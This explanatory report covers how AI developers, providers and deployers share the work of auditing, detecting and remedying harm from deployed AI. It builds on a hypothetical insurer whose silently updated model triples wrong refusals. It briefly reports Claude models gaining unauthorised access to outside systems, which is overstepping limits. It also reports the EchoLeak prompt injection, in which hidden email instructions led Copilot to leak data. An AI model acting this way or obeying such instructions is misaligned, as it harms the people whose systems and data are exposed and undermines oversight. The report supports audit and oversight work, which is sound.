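# Auditing Deployed AI Systems, Detecting and Stopping Harm, and Providing Remedy: How Providers and Deploying Organisations Share the Work

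## Who supplies a deployed AI system, who uses it and who can be harmed

A deployed AI system is one that an organisation is using on real cases. Schools use such systems to score exams, employers to sort CVs and banks to decide who gets a loan. When a deployed system makes harmful mistakes, someone has to notice, find out what happened, stop the mistakes and put things right for the people they hurt. One organisation can rarely do all of this alone, because typically one company trained the underlying model, a second built a product on it, and a third uses that product on its customers or staff.

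An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a finding. An incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Detection means using signals to establish that an incident has happened or is under way. Remedy consists of corrective action, which removes the cause of the incident, and redress, which is what the organisations do for the people harmed, such as reversing a decision or paying compensation.

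### From the model developer to the affected person

The model developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trains the underlying AI model. The provider turns that model into a finished system by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to databases and choosing its settings. Some developers are also providers because they sell their own finished products. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. An affected person is anyone the system's output or action has consequences for, whether or not that person uses the system. For example, a job applicant whose CV a system ranks last is an affected person, and may never learn that the system exists.

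The developer sees traffic from many customers, unless contracts or privacy settings prevent this. It can therefore spot a pattern that would look like a one-off to any single customer, and only it can retrain the model. It generally cannot see whether an answer was right in a particular case. The provider knows how its product works and can change the instructions, the settings and often the model version. The deployer has the case files, complaints and outcomes. It decides how far its staff rely on the system and can stop using it, but it usually cannot alter the model. The affected person may see only the decision, but often knows facts about the case that nobody else in the chain knows.

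Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single actor can see every indicator of harm, because the indicators are spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the applications that build on a model's output. Some harms are so diffuse that neither the provider nor the deployer may be able to detect them unless the people affected report them.

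Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Internal monitoring had caught 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases brought the other 456 to light. Organisations probably catch a larger share than this, because faults they find and fix quietly seldom end up in a public database, a bias that Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, studied production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Automated monitors caught most of those incidents, but people still reported 38.3%. The two studies cover very different populations, so averaging their percentages would be misleading.

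### A health insurer as an example

In a hypothetical example, a health insurer receives 2,000 requests a day to approve treatments. It decides them with a system that a software vendor built on a developer's model. The vendor is the provider, the insurer is the deployer and the patients are the affected persons. On a normal day the system refuses 200 requests, including 20 that it should have approved because the patient's policy covered the treatment. Then a newer version replaces the model, and nobody tells the insurer.

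| Per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Refusals | 200 | 240 |
| Correct refusals | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong refusals | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals as a share of all refusals | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong refusals as a share of all requests | 1% | 3% |

Refusals rise by a fifth while wrong refusals triple. The insurer can easily count refusals, but it can identify the wrong ones only if someone rereads each file and compares it with the policy. The developer sees the usual volume of traffic and quick, well-formed answers. The vendor may see a slightly higher refusal rate at one customer among many. Each wrongly refused patient sees one letter and has no way of knowing that 59 others were wrongly refused too.

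The insurer's staff can decide 500 requests a day by hand, a quarter of the requests it receives. That capacity limits almost everything the insurer can do once it discovers the problem.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Suppose the vendor had tested the system before the sale on 2,000 old requests with known correct answers and found 20 wrong refusals. That result was accurate, and the insurer could reasonably accept it, but the update then replaced the version tested. Repeating the test on the new version would have revealed the change, since a rise from 20 errors to 60 is hard to miss. This would have required someone to know about the update and delay it until the results were in.

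A small test can also miss the difference. If the vendor tries only 100 requests, it should expect about one wrong refusal from the old version and three from the new. But in about 19% of such tests, the new version would by chance produce one wrong refusal or none, and would then look no worse than the old one.

Even a large test, repeated at every update, would cover only the kinds of case its designers thought to include. Sidhu and colleagues point out that evaluations before release check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, whereas real use brings unexpected behaviour, deliberate attacks and purposes nobody planned for. At the insurer, doctors may start to describe a treatment in new words, or a new policy may cover something the old test cases counted as excluded. The error rate can then rise without any change to the software. Testing is still worth doing because it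 is the only check that can catch a fault before it hurts anybody, but it cannot replace monitoring the system in use.

### How records, detection, stopping and remedy depend on one another

Suppose the insurer finds out after ten days, by which time the system has refused 2,400 requests, 600 of them wrongly. If the insurer has a log (a time-stamped record that the system makes automatically as it runs) that includes the model version used for each request, staff can date the change and see which refusals came after it. Without the version number, they can see that refusals went up but not why, and the vendor may reasonably suspect that the insurer's own mix of cases changed.

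The later the insurer detects the fault, the more there is to repair, because each day adds 60 wrong refusals. Even once the insurer knows about the fault, stopping it is not easy. If the insurer switches the system off, staff handle 500 requests a day and 1,500 go undecided. After five days 7,500 patients are waiting, and the delay will harm some of them as surely as a refusal would. The insurer could instead let the system keep approving requests and send every proposed refusal to a person. Staff would then review 240 cases a day, which is well within what they can manage. This option works only if the system allows such a split and if its approvals are sound, which the insurer again has to check from its records.

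The same staff also have to provide redress, and reopening all 2,400 refusals would take almost five days of their full time, which they don't have while they are deciding new refusals. With good records, they can start with the patients most likely to have suffered, and they have the contact details and reasons they need to reverse a decision. Returning to the old model version would help, but the system would still make the 20 wrong refusals a day that it has made all along. Those errors had also gone unnoticed, and the reopened files may provide the first evidence of what causes them.

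### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, assigns duties according to these roles. In the definition reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. In the insurer's case there would therefore be two providers under the Act, the developer for the model and the vendor for the system. The Act, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use.

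The Act's heaviest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must meet the Act's technical requirements (opening of Article 16, in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). These requirements include risk management, suitable data, technical documentation and a design that allows human oversight. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system's performance and must report serious incidents.

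The deployer has a shorter list of duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor the system in operation. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices such products. It must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor hosts the insurer's system and holds the logs, the insurer could have little to keep. The deployer must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions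 about them.

Financial institutions that are already subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. This may apply to insurers, but it is less certain that the rules would lead an insurer to look for wrong refusals as opposed to financial risks.

Deployers do not always realise that any of this is their responsibility. A consultant writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes organisations that regard compliance as "the vendor's job". This account is based on one practitioner's experience with clients and does not measure how common the mistake is. A deployer can also become a provider, for instance by changing an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access, unless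 it clearly ruled out such a change beforehand.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. This requirement would bind the vendor and the developer. The insurer is not a party to their agreement, so it has to secure advance notice of updates through its own contract with the vendor.

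### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and access to certain essential services.

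A provider can still exempt a system with a listed use from high-risk classification if the system does only minor work. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard sets out the four grounds for exemption, which include performing a narrow procedural task and improving the result of a completed human activity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exempt a tool that schedules interviews but classify a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk, even if recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision.

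By that reasoning, a system that decides treatment requests does far too much to count as a procedural aid. But it is unclear whether Annex III lists this use in the first place. Hadjistyllis (2026) notes in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, written for the Actuarial Association of Europe, that the insurance entry concerns risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Deciding whether an existing policy covers an operation is different from setting a customer's premium, so the insurer's system is not clearly high-risk, even though a wrong refusal can harm a patient. An insurer that runs a public health scheme has more reason to expect the high-risk rules to apply, because Annex III also covers some decisions on access to public services.

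The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, also applies whatever the answer. It protects people against decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. Mumtaz and colleagues list human oversight, explanation and the chance to contest the decision among its safeguards.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The Act's high-risk duties for providers and deployers now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates when it amended the Act on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. Sources from 2025 and early 2026 give the old start date of 2 August 2026.

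Lawmakers cited late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as their reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

If the vendor puts its system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, even if Annex III lists its use. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether the rules apply to a private insurer's system could therefore depend on whether a new model version, like the one that tripled the insurer's wrong refusals, counts as a significant change in design.

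## What it means for a deployed AI system to be auditable

A deployed AI system is auditable if an examiner with suitable access can establish what it did and whether it met stated criteria. This depends as much on the criteria as on the records. An examiner can check a file against the criterion "The system must not refuse a treatment that the patient's policy covers", but can apply "The system must treat patients fairly" only after somebody decides what counts as unfair.

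A system can be auditable for one question and not for another. Suppose the health insurer keeps a record of every decision and each patient's sex but deletes the doctors' notes after a week. An examiner could check whether the system refused women more often than men, but not whether the refusals were right.

An examiner can audit a decision without reproducing it. Many AI models give varying answers to the same request, and the developer may have withdrawn the version that made the decision. But if an insurer's AI system refused a claim, for example, and the insurer kept the request, the policy and the answer, an examiner can still compare the answer with the policy, as with a clerk's decision. Finding the cause of the refusal is harder when the decision can't be reproduced, because the examiner cannot change one word in the request and see whether the answer changes.

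### Transparency, explainability and monitoring

Transparency means people can find out how a system works and how an organisation uses it. Explainability means someone can give understandable reasons for an output. Monitoring means watching the system as it runs. The insurer could have any one of these, or auditability, without the other three.

The system is transparent if the vendor publishes its standing instructions and test results, even if it keeps no record of its decisions. A patient can then read how it should work, but nobody can establish what it did with her request. If the vendor keeps the design secret, and the system shows a clerk the reason for each refusal and then deletes it, the system is explainable only while the reason is on the screen. That reason may also be misleading, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its answer.

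A counter that raises an alarm at 300 refusals a day, and keeps no other record, is monitoring. It would not have gone off when refusals rose from 200 to 240. If the insurer archives every request, policy and answer, the system is auditable, because an examiner could open the archive and count the wrong refusals. This holds even if nobody reads the archive, the vendor publishes nothing and the model gives no reasons. But until someone checks the archive, the system can go on wrongly refusing 60 patients a day.

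Public records alone rarely show whether an organisation met its legal duties. Mumtaz and colleagues searched reports of AI incidents for evidence that organisations had complied with the General Data Protection Regulation. Of the 219 incidents to which the regulation applied, 92.2% lacked enough documented evidence to decide either way. The organisations may have held better records internally, so this figure measures only what outsiders could establish, not how many of the systems were auditable.

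### Who audits, what they examine and what they can see

An organisation can audit itself, a customer can audit its supplier if their contract allows it, and an independent body can audit either of them. Auditors call these first-party, second-party and third-party audits.

An audit may examine a management process, meaning the rules and routines by which an organisation builds and runs its AI. It may instead examine the model alone, or the system in use, which includes the vendor's instructions, the insurer's data and the staff who act on the output.

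Some auditors can only query the system, sending test requests and reading the answers. Others have access to the logs, the model's internals (its numerical weights and computations), or the staff and documents. The table shows what an auditor could establish about the insurer's refusals with each combination of object and access.

| Access | Management process | Model | System in use |
|---|---|---|---|
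| Queries only | Little, except that answers changed without notice | Whether the model misreads policy wording in test cases | Whether the system refuses covered treatments in test requests |
| Logs | Whether anyone tested the update first, if the logs include tests | Which model version answered each request | When refusals rose from 200 to 240 a day |
| Model internals | Nothing | Possibly why the new version reads some wording differently | Little, because instructions and data also shape refusals |
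| Staff and documents | Whether the vendor had a rule about announcing updates and followed it | What the developer tested and which weaknesses it knew about | How many refusals were wrong, if the documents include case files and policies |

Who performs the audit affects which of these kinds of access are realistic. When the insurer audits itself, it has the case files and can count wrong refusals, but it cannot see why the model changed, though it can ask for the update records when it audits the vendor as a customer. When the vendor audits itself, it has those records but may have no patient files. An independent body has only what the insurer and the vendor give it. If it gets the insurer's files, it can reach the same count as the insurer's own staff, and a patient or regulator has more reason to believe the independent body's count.

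Auditing the files is also much more efficient than sending test queries. A test of 100 ordinary requests can easily miss the effect of the update, because so few requests end in a wrong refusal. If the auditor instead draws 100 of each version's refusals at random from the files, about 25 of the new version's should be wrong, compared with about 10 of the old version's. The chance of finding ten or fewer wrong refusals in the new version's sample is below one in a thousand. But sampling refusals cannot detect treatments that the system wrongly approved.

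Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, tested the model's capabilities by querying it. METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the model's programming interface and used five tasks to study how far the model might speed up AI research. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Because the tests measured the model's abilities without such a criterion, they were not an audit.

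### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct the failings it finds. A certification body then reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check that the organisation has these routines and follows them. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly follow-up visits.

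Suppose the vendor holds such a certificate. Under its procedure, engineers must test major model updates and warn customers about them, and a team leader decides which updates are major. The team leader classes the new version as minor. The vendor has followed its procedure and its records are in order, but the system wrongly refuses 60 patients a day. The certificate can remain valid because the standard sets no maximum rate of wrong refusals and the certification body does not have to reread any refusals. The certificate's stated scope may also leave out the product the insurer bought.

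The certificate is still somewhat useful to the insurer. A vendor with no procedure for handling updates ought to fail the audit, so the insurer can ask a certified vendor for its procedure and would then see that it does not define "major".

### The argument for an independent auditor

The argument for independent audit rests on four premises:

1. An organisation that audits itself has a reason to overlook or play down faults.
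2. An outsider has less of a reason to do so.
3. An outsider can get enough access to reach a sound finding.
4. Findings lead to change.

The insurer is an example of the first premise, because it saves money on every treatment it wrongly refuses. The vendor would rather blame an unusual mix of cases than its own update. The objection is that organisations also have good reasons to look for faults, because lawsuits and lost customers are expensive, and that insiders know best where to look. Some organisations do publish unwelcome findings. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

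But a willing self-auditor can still miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The search found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR's review, Anthropic itself discovered that the search had missed a set containing a fourth. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. The original gap looks like an ordinary mistake rather than a result of bias, so it is stronger evidence for a second look than for the concern that conflicts of interest distort self-audits.

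### Who pays the auditor

The usual objection to the second premise is that an auditor whom the vendor chooses and pays will want the vendor's business next year. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out Anthropic's conditions for independence, which include that the evaluator hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

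Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that such arrangements are far from independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

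The premise requires only that an outsider have a weaker conflict of interest than the company, and METR has published criticism that Anthropic had no commercial reason to want. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Such criticism makes it hard to dismiss METR as a mouthpiece, although outsiders cannot know whether its ties to Anthropic softened other judgements.

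A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the vendor a fee, or the vendor's customers could jointly pay for the audit. Either method would weaken the auditor's incentive to please the vendor. Social ties between auditors and vendors would remain, especially in a field with few qualified people.

### Access and trade secrets

Companies object to the third premise, arguing that full access would expose their trade secrets. Anthropic also argues that some safety information could help malicious actors. It responds by letting evaluators see confidential material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), in October 2026 it gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but kept the power to require some redactions.

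A review that METR had begun under earlier, narrower terms shows why confidential material matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reader of the public report could have accepted the same rating but trusted the safeguards too much, a mistake that becomes important as models grow more capable.

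Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

In November, METR published a second pair of documents after getting much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was "not yet" speeding up research by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, although it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97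 from one of the company's indicators.

Readers could not check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR still had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

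Secrecy does not always limit an audit this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

All this access was voluntary. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system. That right would address Gyges's point about revocable authority, but not the concern about social ties.

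Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle at the insurer, because an auditor can count wrong refusals without seeing the model's weights or the vendor's code. The confidential material is mostly patients' medical records, which the auditor can read on the insurer's premises with the names removed.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Better access would not solve these problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does divide its case on misalignment into numbered claims, including one that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". But two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same evidence justifies "unlikely", though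 they would disagree much less often about whether an insurance policy covers a hip operation.

### Whether findings lead to change

New York City's Local Law 144 has tested the fourth premise on hiring tools since July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year and must publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how narrow the check is, since it covers only disparate impact by race and gender. The main measure is the impact ratio:

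impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

This measure would also miss the insurer's problem. Suppose half of the 2,000 daily requests come from women, and the system at first approves 90% of requests from each sex. If all 40 additional wrong refusals went to women, the system would still approve 86% of their requests, and the impact ratio would be 0.96 even though wrong refusals had tripled. If the extra refusals were split equally between the sexes, the ratio would stay at 1.

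For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the publications the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored its duty.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the law. The December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY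 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT firm's blog post that also reports two complaints in two years. The 17 violations were unproven, but a few borderline judgements can't explain so wide a gap. The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

METR's reviews have also led to changes, mostly to documents. Anthropic revised its report while METR was working on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR expected further revisions after its criticism of the February 2026 report. A more accurate risk report helps readers but does not by itself make a model safer.

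Supporters of independent audit can reply that the findings in these cases were useful but the consequences were weak. An auditor who tells the insurer that 25% of its refusals are wrong has no power to make it stop. A regulator that can fine the insurer has that power, and so does a large employer that can move its staff to another insurer.

### What six AI companies agreed with the White House

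In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies set dates in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

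By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December commitment before its auditor has examined anything. The commitment also covers only these six companies. If one of them developed the model behind the insurer's system, that company's auditor might examine how the company tests new versions, but could not see the insurer's case files unless the insurer allowed it.

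## Which records an audit or investigation needs

Suppose the insurer's system refuses to pay for a hip operation that a patient's policy covers, and she complains. An investigator has to establish what information the system had, how it used that information and who let the refusal stand. If the vendor hosts the system and the developer runs the model on its own servers, the investigator needs nine kinds of record, and no single company holds them all.

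| Record | What it contains in this case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The doctor's request and notes, as the system received them | Insurer and vendor |
| Retrieved documents | The policy clauses the system looked up, with their dates | Vendor; the insurer has the policy itself |
| Prompt and configuration | The full text sent to the model, including its standing instructions, and the settings in force | Vendor |
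| Exact model version | The dated version that answered, not just the product name | Developer, and the vendor if it noted the version |
| Output | The model's answer before anyone changed it | Vendor, and the developer if it keeps data |
| Tool calls | The searches and database queries the system made, with their results | Vendor; the insurer for queries to its own databases |
| Permissions | What the system could read, and whether it could refuse without a person's approval | Vendor and insurer |
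| Human edits | What a clerk changed, and when | Insurer |
| Final decision | The letter the patient received | Insurer |

If the retrieved clauses come from last year's policy, the fault lies in the document store. If the clauses are current but the output gets them wrong, the investigator should look at the model and its instructions. If the output was "approve" but the letter was a refusal, a clerk or later software changed the result. Without the retrieved documents, the investigator could not tell an outdated policy from a misread one, because either could produce the same refusal.

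Logs of this kind can still miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient where failures arise from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. At the insurer, a log entry may show that a clerk confirmed the refusal but not whether the clerk read the policy. Recording when the clerk opened the file would help, because a confirmation four seconds later would show that the clerk had not checked the policy. These records would also let the insurer time its staff all day, and Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers.

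Ojewale and colleagues also want organisations to record approvals and exceptions, with the reasons, in the same log as technical events. The vendor's log would then record which team leader classed the model update as minor, and why. Their own example is an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions were live and who approved them, but these facts are often scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and emails.

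### Combining records from several companies

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. When parts of a system run on separate machines, each part may keep its own log, and operators struggle to collect and combine them. Communication delays also make it impossible to capture the state of every agent in a large group at the same instant. The report collects practitioners' difficulties but does not measure how often fragmented logs have caused an investigation to fail.

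Even matching one request across two logs can be hard. The insurer's 2,000 requests arrive at about four a minute over an eight-hour day. If the vendor's and developer's clocks may differ by up to a minute either way, about eight of the developer's entries could belong to the hip operation. The companies can identify the right entry if the vendor attaches a request number to every call and each company copies it into its log. They have to set this up beforehand, because nobody can reliably add the number to old entries.

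Companies may also be unwilling or unable to hand over their logs. Rao and colleagues cite privacy promises to business customers and legal limits on sharing personal data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could instead publish a signed reference to a record and a few harmless details, such as the model version. The developer could then confirm which version handled the hip operation without releasing the prompt. That would show whether the update was involved, but not why the new version got the case wrong.

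### Extra records for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases and email. Suppose the insurer's system is an agent that looks up each policy itself. The database fails to respond, and the agent refuses the hip operation because it found no evidence of cover.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the companies built the agent, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice or understand information, or to choose or carry out a suitable action. The term "cognitive" only classifies behaviour and does not imply that agents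 think as people do.

The failed database is a contextual factor, and the tool's error log would show it. The scaffolding log would show whether the error message reached the model. If the scaffolding dropped the message and passed on an empty result, the agent's design contributed to the refusal, which is a system factor. If the message reached the model and the model treated "no response" as "not covered", the agent made a cognitive error. Its reasoning trace, the working text that some models write before answering, might show this directly. The causes can also combine, since a better-designed agent would have passed the case to a person when the database failed.

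For each group of causes, Ezell and colleagues list the records that would help to identify it:

| Record | Causes it can help identify |
|---|---|
| User's request and outside information, such as web pages | Contextual |
| Tool versions, errors and state | Contextual |
| System documentation and change logs | System |
| Logs of the scaffolding's components | System |
| Reasoning traces, responses and actions | System, contextual and cognitive |

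Ezell and colleagues caution that reasoning traces, which look like the most useful of these records, do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. An investigator should therefore check a trace against the other logs. If the trace refers to a missing policy but the database log shows a successful lookup, the trace is wrong about at least that step.

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders could tell from public information that the malicious email got past Copilot's filters, but not whether the model failed to distinguish these instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. The two faults could need different repairs, and outsiders would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to tell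 which one Microsoft had to fix.

### Why rerunning a request may give a different answer

Rerunning the hip request once can mislead an investigator who relies on the result instead of the records. A language model usually calculates a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the new version has a 30% chance of refusing this request, a single rerun will most likely end in approval, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the system handles such cases well. In 20 reruns, the chance of seeing no refusal is below one in a thousand.

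Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, or by reusing the seed, the number that starts the random draw. Small differences may remain, because computers that process many requests together can add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The policy database or the model may also have changed since the refusal.

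Version pinning deals with changes to the model. The vendor requests a specific dated version instead of a name that always points to the latest one. If the vendor had done this, the insurer would have kept the old model until the vendor decided to switch. The drawbacks are that improvements arrive later and that pinning only works while the developer keeps the old version running.

An investigator can check the refusal against the policy using only a stored trace (the saved prompt, retrieved documents, tool results and output), without a rerun. If both versions of the model are still available, the investigator can also give each version the same stored documents and tool results 100 times. If the old version refused twice and the new one 30 times, the update would be the likely cause. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the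 same model version and running conditions.

### How a tamper-evident log works

The companies that keep the logs may have reasons to change them. After a complaint, the insurer might want to change a recorded refusal to an approval, and the vendor might want to alter a version number. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) traces the technique back at least to Schneier and Kelsey, who published a well-known design in 1999.

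The technique uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. The log links its records with the formula

h_i = H(h_{i-1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is the hash stored with it, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end.

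1. The software starts from a fixed value, h_0.
2. It joins the first record to h_0, hashes the result and stores the hash as h_1.
3. It joins the second record to h_1 and hashes the result to get h_2, and so on for every later record.
4. To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation from the start and compares each result with the stored hash.

Ojewale and colleagues' software does this with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and reports the position of the first mismatch. The following example uses a toy function that anyone can check with a calculator, which joins the digits and takes the remainder after division by 97. Each record is a three-digit request number followed by 1 for an approval or 0 for a refusal, and h_0 is 00. Someone then changes the second record from 1020 to 1021, which turns a refusal into an approval.

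| Original record | Digits to hash | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 (request 101, approved) | 001011 | 41 | 41 |
| 1020 (request 102, refused) | 411020 | 31 | 32 |
| 1031 (request 103, approved) | 311031 | 49 | 58 |

The auditor calculates 32 for the second record, finds 31 in the log and knows that something has changed. If the forger also replaces the stored 31 with 32, the mismatch moves to the third record, where the calculation now gives 58 and the log has 49. With only 97 possible hashes, a forger could easily find a different record that gives the same hash. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible hashes, so finding one is infeasible in practice.

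A forger who controls the whole log can replace the 49 as well, and the chain will then pass every check. A copy of the latest hash, kept where the forger cannot change it, exposes the forgery. The insurer could send the hash to an outside auditor every evening, and the auditor would notice that 49 had become 58. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests storage that prevents later changes or a public transparency log, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain.

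### What an intact chain cannot show

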